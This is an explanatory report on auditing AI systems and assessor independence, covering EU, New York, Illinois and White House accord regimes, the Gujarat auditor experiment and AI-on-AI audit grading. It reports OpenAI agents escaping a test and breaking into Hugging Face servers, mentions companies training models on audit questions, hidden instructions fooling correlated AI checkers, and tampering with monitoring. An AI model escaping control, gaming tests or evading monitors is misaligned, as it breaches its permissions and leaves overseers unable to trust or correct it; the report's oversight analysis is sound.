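The European Union treats risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act as the starting point for assessing AI systems that are part of very large platforms. These assessments and audits are in their fourth year and apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

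At least once a year, each platform must assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform must consider how its design, such as the algorithm that recommends videos, contributes to these risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

The platform must also pay an independent auditor to check each year whether it complied with the Act. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the Commission's rules require reasonable assurance. Much of this work is assurance in the narrow sense. For example, an auditor can fairly easily check whether a platform has a complaints system and publishes figures on the posts it removes.

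Auditing the risk assessment is harder. The auditor has to judge whether the platform identified and analysed its risks diligently, which is risk review, and there are few agreed criteria for this. For many duties, auditors start from benchmarks that the platform supplies. For example, the Act requires a "timely" response to reports of illegal content, and a platform might tell its auditor that it counts 48 hours as timely. The auditor can criticise that benchmark, but two platforms with the same audit result may still have met very different standards.

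In November 2024, platforms published the first audit reports, many of them written by large accounting firms. The auditors reached positive conclusions on most duties, but several platforms still received a negative opinion overall, because one negative conclusion is enough to cause that. The overall opinion doesn't distinguish one small failure from twenty serious ones, so comparing platforms requires reading the conclusions on each duty.

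Some auditors declined to say whether a platform had complied with some of the most disputed duties when the Commission had already opened proceedings against it. This is understandable, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left the public without an audit conclusion where there was most reason for concern. The Commission has settled some of these disputes itself, for example by fining X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers.

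In 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and a network of civil society groups analysed the first risk assessments that platforms had published. They found that platforms wrote mostly about harmful things users post, and much less about how recommendation algorithms and other design choices add to the harm. The platforms also published too little data for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards worked. For example, a platform might report that it had stopped recommending extreme diet videos to teenagers without saying how many teenagers saw such videos before and after the change.

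These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but anyone can confirm from the reports that the figures are missing. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from platforms to study systemic risks. If platforms cooperate, researchers may answer questions that the published audits leave open.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has much more precise criteria. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

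The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. For a tool that selects applicants, a group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants selected, divided by the share selected in the group with the highest rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.83 |
| **White women** | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0.83 |
| **Black men** | 150 | 72 | 48% | 1.00 |
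| **Black women** | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.42 |

The ratio for Black women is 20% ÷ 48%, or 0.42, far below the 0.8 that US agencies have long used as a rough warning level for discrimination. An auditor who looked only at sex or only at race could easily miss this, because the ratio is 0.85 for women as a whole compared with men and also 0.85 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The city requires all three calculations, which is a strength of the law.

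But the law sets no pass mark. An employer can post the 0.42 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although doing so might violate other laws against discrimination. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The audit also doesn't show whether the tool chooses good employees. A program that picked applicants at random would be useless for that, but with enough applicants its impact ratios would be close to 1. An employer may also be able to rely on an audit that combines data from several companies, and the combined ratios could look fine even if the tool treats that employer's applicants badly.

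Early compliance was hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

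For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, whose accounts help explain the low numbers. Most companies considered their tools exempt after lobbying had narrowed the definition. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the companies that sell the tools.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two in the two years from July 2023. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same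 companies.

The word "potential" is important because the Comptroller's auditors couldn't settle every question about which tools the law covers. Still, such a large difference suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Even a perfect formula doesn't help them if employers can skip the audit unnoticed.

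### What Illinois will audit

Illinois requires a different kind of audit for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must undergo an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California's and New York's laws have no equivalent requirement.

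The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include attacks with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. A sepsis tool that harmed patients one at a time would fall outside the definition.

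From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. From the same date, the developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the law that contains these duties.

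The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 70% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score correctly and added the safeguards. But the developer can comply fully even if 70% is far too high or the test measures the wrong thing. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise less.

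The audit requires some judgment. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. A good auditor could use this assessment to show that a safeguard is documented but not applied in practice. But the auditor doesn't have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe or decide whether it is acceptable.

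The law also leaves unclear whether the audit must cover incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different section from the one the auditor checks. The law also allows developers to follow an equivalent federal rule instead, and describes such a rule as requiring audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. Legislators may have thought they had required both in Illinois. Auditors should ask for the incident records anyway, since the framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

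The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can restrict copying and note-taking for security reasons. These limits may be justified for details about weapons, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a conclusion if someone later challenges it.

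Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The developer generally has to describe and justify its redactions, so readers will know that it removed something, even if they can't see the most important finding.

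Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small relative to the companies' revenues, so the published report may influence them more. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

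### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors much sooner. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

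The structure resembles the one in banks, where developers, validators and internal auditors have separate jobs. Bank supervisors can examine the result and act on it, but the accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House announced some on December 3 after a meeting with the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House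 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore comes a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls they will assess. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner should decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an assurance engagement. An auditor who signs a contract in December could legitimately insist on agreeing criteria with the company first, and name them in the report. But six companies might then have six different sets of criteria, and clean reports on different companies couldn't be compared.

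The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. In December the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is part of running the system, and an auditor who does it will later have to judge their own work. If the companies want an outsider to monitor their models continuously, they would do better to hire someone other than the auditor.

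How long a control has been running also limits what an auditor can conclude about it. Suppose a company promises that staff will review every week whether its AI agents have accessed systems they shouldn't. In February 2027 an auditor could say whether the review is well designed and whether staff have started doing it, but not that it works reliably. By the calculation used earlier for Birchwood's nurses, the auditor would need 59 weekly reviews without a failure, which would take more than a year, to say with 95% confidence that the control fails less than 5% of the time.

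Some controls happen even less often. If a company tests each new model before release and releases six in a year, the auditor can examine all six tests and report exactly what happened. But six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, so they give little assurance about the seventh release. With so few tests, the auditor would learn more by examining how the company ran each one and trying to find a dangerous behaviour it missed.

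Without agreed criteria, an auditor can still carry out a list of specific checks and report the findings without an overall conclusion, a service accountants call agreed-upon procedures. The auditor could also assess the risk independently, as METR has done for several developers, and explain the reasoning behind the assessment. Either report could be valuable, but neither should state that the company's controls are effective.

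There is a case for starting audits before the rules are ready, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and auditors who have tried to test real controls can tell them which standards are too vague to use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", but for it to be useful to anyone outside the companies, each auditor's first report would have to state which models and controls the auditor examined, over what period and against which criteria. The accord directs the auditors' reports to the board committees, so if a company doesn't publish its report, outsiders will have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

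## What makes an assessor independent

An auditor that a company hires under the White House accord is a third party in the sense that the company doesn't employ the auditor's staff. But a company can also influence an assessor through money, the choice of method, access to evidence and control over publication. An assessor may be independent in some of these respects and not in others, so it helps to check each separately.

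| Part | What to ask | A weak point in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | Do the assessors work for anyone who builds, sells or uses the system? | Bank validators work for the bank that uses the model. |
| **Money** | Who pays, and can they hire someone else next year? | PIP chose and paid the certifier of its breast implants. |
| **Method** | Who chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass? | Online platforms supply many of the benchmarks for their own audits. |
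| **Evidence** | Can the assessor see enough, and could anyone have altered it? | AI developers in Illinois will be able to restrict an auditor's note-taking. |
| **Publication** | Can the assessor publish an unwelcome finding? | Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review on automated research, though it didn't. |

### Inside or outside the organisation

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, defines three types according to their independence. In its 2012 edition, a type A body is a third party that is not involved in designing, making, supplying, using or maintaining the kind of thing it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may inspect for outside customers too. It doesn't have to be a separate unit, so it needs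 safeguards to stop people from inspecting their own work.

A consultancy that sells no software could be a type A body for hospitals. Birchwood's own safety unit would be type B. A software company's testing department would be type C if it also tested other firms' products.

EU railway law lets all three types act as an AsBo, the body that reviews an operator's risk assessment. Jovicic explains that some technical fields have so few experts that an operator can't always find one outside the company. In those cases the EU rail agency may prefer competence to full independence, because an assessor who doesn't understand the system can't assess it well. An in-house assessor must still be independent of the change and free of financial pressure.

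AI has the same shortage of competent outsiders. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff who assess the safety of the most capable models. But the rail agency's argument supports using an insider only when no competent outsider is available. A company that prefers an insider can easily claim that none is, so it should at least have to name the outsiders it approached.

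The types also leave out much about financial independence. A type A body may get most of its income from one client, while an employee of a type B body may have a secure salary whatever they find.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

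The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

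Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
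- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

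Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. These firms reported more truthfully where they no longer gained from lying, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

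The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

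The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on honesty. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Those readings were probably genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The experiment also can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But each part probably depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some re-testing. If nobody re-tests, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the figures. Two years may also be too short for other problems to appear, such as collusion between the colleges and the auditors.

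Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. Under the permanent scheme, plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research, lists the fixed price and rechecks by academic auditors among the changes, but not the accuracy bonus.

### What carries over to AI

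Regulators could copy the Gujarat system fairly closely wherever an AI audit produces a number that somebody else can check. For the sepsis tool, a health regulator could assign a testing firm at random, pay it from a charge on all makers, and ask a university to repeat one test in five. If each test has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, a firm that falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8^10).

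Software is easier to recheck than waste water, which can change between visits. A stored version of the sepsis tool should give the same scores on the same records, so a large discrepancy would point to an error or a lie.

A risk assessment can't be checked against a single agreed measurement. Even a sepsis model's accuracy score depends on which accepted definition of sepsis the assessor uses, and two honest assessors could disagree even more about how often a tired nurse will ignore an alarm. A different answer from a second assessor therefore doesn't by itself show that the first was biased.

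An accuracy bonus could do harm if it paid assessors more for agreeing with a second assessor. The safest strategy would be to guess what most assessors would write, and anyone who reported an unusual hazard would lose money. It would be better to re-test only the parts of an assessment that have a definite answer, such as the number of alarms on a ward and the share that staff answered, and to have a reviewer examine the reasoning behind the rest.

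Random assignment also requires a large pool of interchangeable assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and a visit took about a day. Learning how a large AI company works may take months, so replacing the auditor every year would waste much of the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

Finally, Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. An employer in New York can publish a bias audit with terrible results and keep using the hiring tool, so a more honest auditor there might better inform the public without changing how the employer hires.

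### Who else could pay

Organisations that assess frontier AI are currently funded mostly by philanthropy and by the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, warns that auditors who compete for these companies' contracts may end up approving their claims without proper scrutiny. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient to prevent this, because the auditor may still want the client to renew the contract.

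A common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. This limit is hard to apply in such a small industry. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and each paid the same, each would provide 17% of its income. The auditor could get below the limit by taking on other kinds of client. It shouldn't sell consulting to the companies it audits, because that would give it another reason to keep them happy.

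Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers but don't recommend one yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Each has its own weakness:

- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want an accurate answer. But an insurer has little financial reason to care about harms its policy excludes, or about losses far above the maximum it would pay.
- **A fund run by a regulator** is closest to what worked in Gujarat. It depends on a regulator that wants to hear bad news and has the staff to act on it.
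- **Business customers**, such as hospitals, want safe products. But each has a reason to wait for another customer to pay for the audit.
- **A levy on the whole industry** makes everyone contribute. If an industry body also picks the auditors, though, the companies are still choosing them, only collectively.

A levy that a regulator collects and spends looks like the best starting point, because the company would neither pay the auditor directly nor choose it. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, which would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. There is less reason to doubt their criticism of audited companies paying their own auditors, because it applies to some of their own income.

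### How much an auditor can see

The proposal also sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an auditor can conclude without taking the company's word for it.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Can query several versions of a model and switch off some safeguards; sees a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
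| **2, moderate** | Several months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's inner workings, records of computing use, internal safety arguments, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| **3, high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
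| **4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records throughout, tests of the hardware, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. These checks could reveal careless work or selectively chosen results, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor can't safely assume even that, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an AI safety agreement.

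Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, but they require payment by someone other than the audited company only from level 3. That seems too late. Full access to a company's models is technically hard to arrange safely, whereas paying a level 1 auditor from a common fund requires no new technology. Even though the Gujarat auditors only took samples of water and air, changing who paid them was one of the changes that together made their reports more honest.

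Deep access is also of limited use if the company chooses the tests. A company that asks an auditor to confirm that its model refuses to answer 500 listed questions about weapons could have trained the model on exactly those questions. Under the proposal, auditors choose their own tests, decide what counts as success and widen the inquiry if they find something worrying. The company promises not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them. It can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records the company's objections.

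Companies have good reason to protect some information, because a stolen model or leaked security plan could cause harm. Auditors can often examine such information safely by reading documents on the company's premises or running tests in a sealed computing environment. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, the company would be safer hiding the evidence.

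### When the checker is also an AI

Auditors increasingly use AI agents for some checks. An agent may belong to an independent firm but run on the same model as the system it checks. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

| Grade | Who controls the audit | What the two AI systems share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
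| **0** | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and safeguards | The system itself, which wrote the account |
| **1** | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the company that supplies the AI, which holds the logs |
| **2** | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the record was made, without leaving a trace |
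| **3** | An organisation that an outside party appoints and pays | No trained component, with fixed rules for the key checks | Nobody without leaving a trace, unless they broke the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. They can bribe the auditor, exploit a blind spot shared by the auditor's model and the audited one, or change the records. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the audited system's own model to read that system's own account of its work.

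The grades are useful, but borderline cases need care. Ghanem and Al-Bander give EU notified bodies a 3 for control, yet a manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, an arrangement that fits their description of a 2.

The scale for shared technology addresses a mistake that is easy to make. Suppose one AI misses 10% of the errors in Birchwood's discharge letters, and the hospital adds a second AI that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

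0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.5, the hospital would overlook 55 of every 1,000 errors (5.5%) instead of 10. With a correlation of 1, it would overlook 100 (10%), because the second AI would catch none of the errors the first missed.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. If the correlation between every pair of checkers is ρ, *n* checkers are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two checkers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2.

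Models from one family are likely to make the same mistakes because they share much of their training. A hidden instruction in a document that fools one will tend to fool the others, and a model may also favour text like its own. Using another company's model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Those judges were rating text, so the figure for audits could differ.

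Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated what various audits would achieve under assumptions they chose themselves. They considered faults that the audited system had missed and took each audit's worst result across four kinds of fault. An outside firm whose AI came from the same model family would catch and report 8.9% of these faults. An in-house team with different technology and well-protected records would catch and report 51.6%, even though they assumed it would report only 60% of what it found, compared with 90% for the outside firm. Under a less favourable assumption about the different technology, the in-house figure fell to 30.6%, still much higher than the outside firm's.

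These percentages aren't measurements, and they leave out any faults that human auditors would find on their own. But they are a good reason not to pay for an outside firm and then let it run the same model. They also show a weakness in using the lowest grade as a summary. The in-house team gets a 1 overall, but in the calculation it does better than an audit with a 2 on every scale, which catches 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

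Even a record nobody has altered can mislead. Birchwood's alert log might be authentic but stop at midnight because the disk was full. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which cases it covers and what it leaves out. Current rules deal much more with who the auditor is than with these questions. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO/IEC 42006 covers the impartiality of certifiers but not whether their tools share a model with the client's, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but doesn't require protection that would reveal tampering.

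### Publishing, and talking to staff

An assessor may soften a report without being asked to. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies take part in outside evaluations of frontier AI voluntarily, so an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model. The contracts are usually confidential, and companies sometimes don't name the evaluators. They propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. That is a reasonable compromise if the auditor can say publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.

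Assessors also need employees to talk to them frankly, because documents seldom show when staff ignore a procedure. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult it can be to get frank answers. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

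On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

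The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

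Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether anyone broke a rule, or whether the rule was reasonable. The accounts could be partly compatible, because a company may regard as a breach what an employee regards as part of the job. OpenAI did invite METR in, which a company determined to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do. But the researchers fear that how the company has talked about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, METR and other evaluators may hear less from OpenAI's staff and will have no easy way to find out what staff chose not to mention.

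A written agreement could prevent much of this. Before the work starts, the company and the assessor could agree on which employees may talk to the assessor, about what and through which channel. The company would promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits, and someone outside the employee's chain of command would decide unclear cases. These terms would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. The assessor could also publish how many people they interviewed and whether a manager was in the room.

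### Does risk assessment need the same independence?

Risk assessment arguably needs at least as much independence as assurance, because bias in it is harder to detect. If an assurance practitioner confirms an accuracy score of 0.84 when the true figure is 0.74, someone can repeat the test and expose the error. A risk assessor who wants Birchwood's next contract can make an unacceptable risk look acceptable through several small choices, without stating anything false. For example, they can assume that nurses will answer 90% of alarms when 75% is just as plausible, and report 17 missed cases a year without mentioning that the figure could be 30.

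The opposing argument is that assurance and risk assessment serve different people. Assurance is mainly for outsiders who can't check the claim themselves, so they have little reason to trust an insider's work, however good. A risk assessment is primarily for the organisation that has to decide what to do, and it depends on knowledge of the place where the system is used. On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse who works there knows things that a visiting assessor may not learn in two days. US bank regulators reason similarly when they give more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validator's place in the organisation.

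This second argument is persuasive about who should employ the assessor, but it doesn't justify giving up the other parts of independence. An employee of Birchwood can assess the tool well if the manager who bought it can't choose the method, edit the findings or set the employee's pay. An outside firm hired by the same manager may have none of those protections. The argument for insiders is also weaker when the harm falls on people outside the organization, such as good borrowers a bank wrongly refuses.

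Assurance therefore most needs an assessor from a separate organisation, funding that the audited company doesn't control, and records that nobody could have altered. The choice of method matters somewhat less, because the criteria already settle much of it. For a risk assessment, the assessor's freedom to choose the questions matters most. For example, a manager who lets the assessor visit Birchwood only during the day can get a favourable answer without changing any figures.

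## Which body should do which task, and in what order

An assessor independent of the developer may know too little about the system to be useful. The people who know a system well have usually built, bought or worked with it, so they have reasons to want a favorable result. Eight kinds of body could do part of the work.

| Body | What it knows | What it can see | What it loses if it is wrong | At work on AI in 2025 or 2026 |
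|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | How the product works | Code, training data, test results | Sales and damages, though contracts often cap these | Anthropic reported on the risks of its own models |
| **Deployer** | The setting and the staff | Local records and habits, seldom the code | Harmed patients or customers, legal claims | Mass General Brigham tested Epic's sepsis model in its own hospitals |
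| **Accredited certifier** | A standard and how to audit against it | Policies, procedures, samples of records | Fees and its accreditation | BSI certifies AI management systems |
| **Accounting firm** | Evidence, controls and independence rules | Whatever the client must hand over | Reputation, damages, professional discipline | Large firms audit online platforms under EU law |
| **Specialist evaluator** | How AI systems fail | What its contract allows | Reputation | METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports |
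| **Regulator or state institute** | The law, and patterns across many companies | What the law compels or companies offer | Public trust, but seldom money | The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models |
| **Insurer** | Claims from many customers | Application forms and claims | Payouts, up to the policy limit | Insurers consider assurance when they decide on cover |
| **Academics or civil society** | Research methods, or the people affected | Public data and what partners share | Reputation | University researchers compared Epic's model at four health systems |

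Neither the sepsis tool's maker nor Birchwood can do the whole job, because the maker can't see Birchwood's rota and Birchwood can't see the training data. Outside bodies are more independent, but they see only what they are shown or can legally demand. A regulator usually gets more blame for allowing a dangerous tool than for delaying a useful one, which may make it too cautious. A certifier that needs the client's next fee is more likely to be too lenient.

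### The case for letting the deployer assess

The main argument for giving the risk assessment to the deployer runs as follows:

1. How much harm a system can do depends on how and where people use it.
2. The deployer knows that use better than anyone else.
3. Whoever accepts a risk should answer for it.
4. So the deployer should assess the risk, and an outsider should review the assessment.

The part of the conclusion that requires an outsider needs a further premise, that people tend to judge their own plans too kindly. The Nimrod safety case is a good reason to accept that premise.

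The claim that risk depends on use fits the sepsis tool, but some dangers arise before any customer is involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so no customer's assessment could have prevented the break-in. The argument still holds if OpenAI counts as the deployer, since it was running the agents. OpenAI would then have to assess its own tests, and an outsider would have to review that assessment.

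Small deployers are a harder case. A clinic with twelve staff may use an AI tool to sort referrals. Its receptionist knows exactly what happens to a referral marked "routine", but nobody there can design a test of the tool. The UK technology department's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* reports that many organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones, struggle with the complexity of AI governance standards. The clinic can still supply the local facts and pay somebody else to analyse them, perhaps sharing the cost with nearby clinics. Its owner would sign the resulting assessment but might not understand it, so the assessor should first ask them to explain how the tool is most likely to hurt a patient and what the staff would do about it.

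A small deployer also can't force a provider to hand over evidence. Soder and Oueslati (2025) write in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that car manufacturers can demand extensive certificates from their suppliers, while European startups that use a large company's AI model usually get "take it or leave it" terms. The UK government found that companies withhold information from assessors to protect commercial secrets, and because they don't know what an assessor needs and fear sharing too much.

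A deployer such as a clinic can test some things without the provider's help, including how often the tool is right about the clinic's own patients. If it needs evidence that only the provider has, and the provider won't share it, the prudent choice is to leave the tool switched off. But one clinic's refusal to use the tool won't change a large provider's policy, so somebody with more power, such as a regulator or a large group of buyers, has to demand the evidence once on behalf of everyone.

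Soder and Oueslati proposed that the EU require an outside assessment of general-purpose models unless the developer had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. A developer could get around that rule by offering a low fee or an impossible deadline, so it should have to publish the terms it offered. Even with the rule, the clinic would need to assess its own use.

The argument is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the bank's credit-scoring model wrongly refuses 1,000 good borrowers a year. The bank loses the $300 it would have earned from each, or $300,000 in total. If each borrower loses $2,000 through more expensive credit or missed work, together they lose $2 million. Fixing the model for $500,000 a year would be worthwhile for the bank and borrowers combined, but not for the bank alone. A competent and honest assessment by the bank could therefore recommend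 leaving the fault unfixed.

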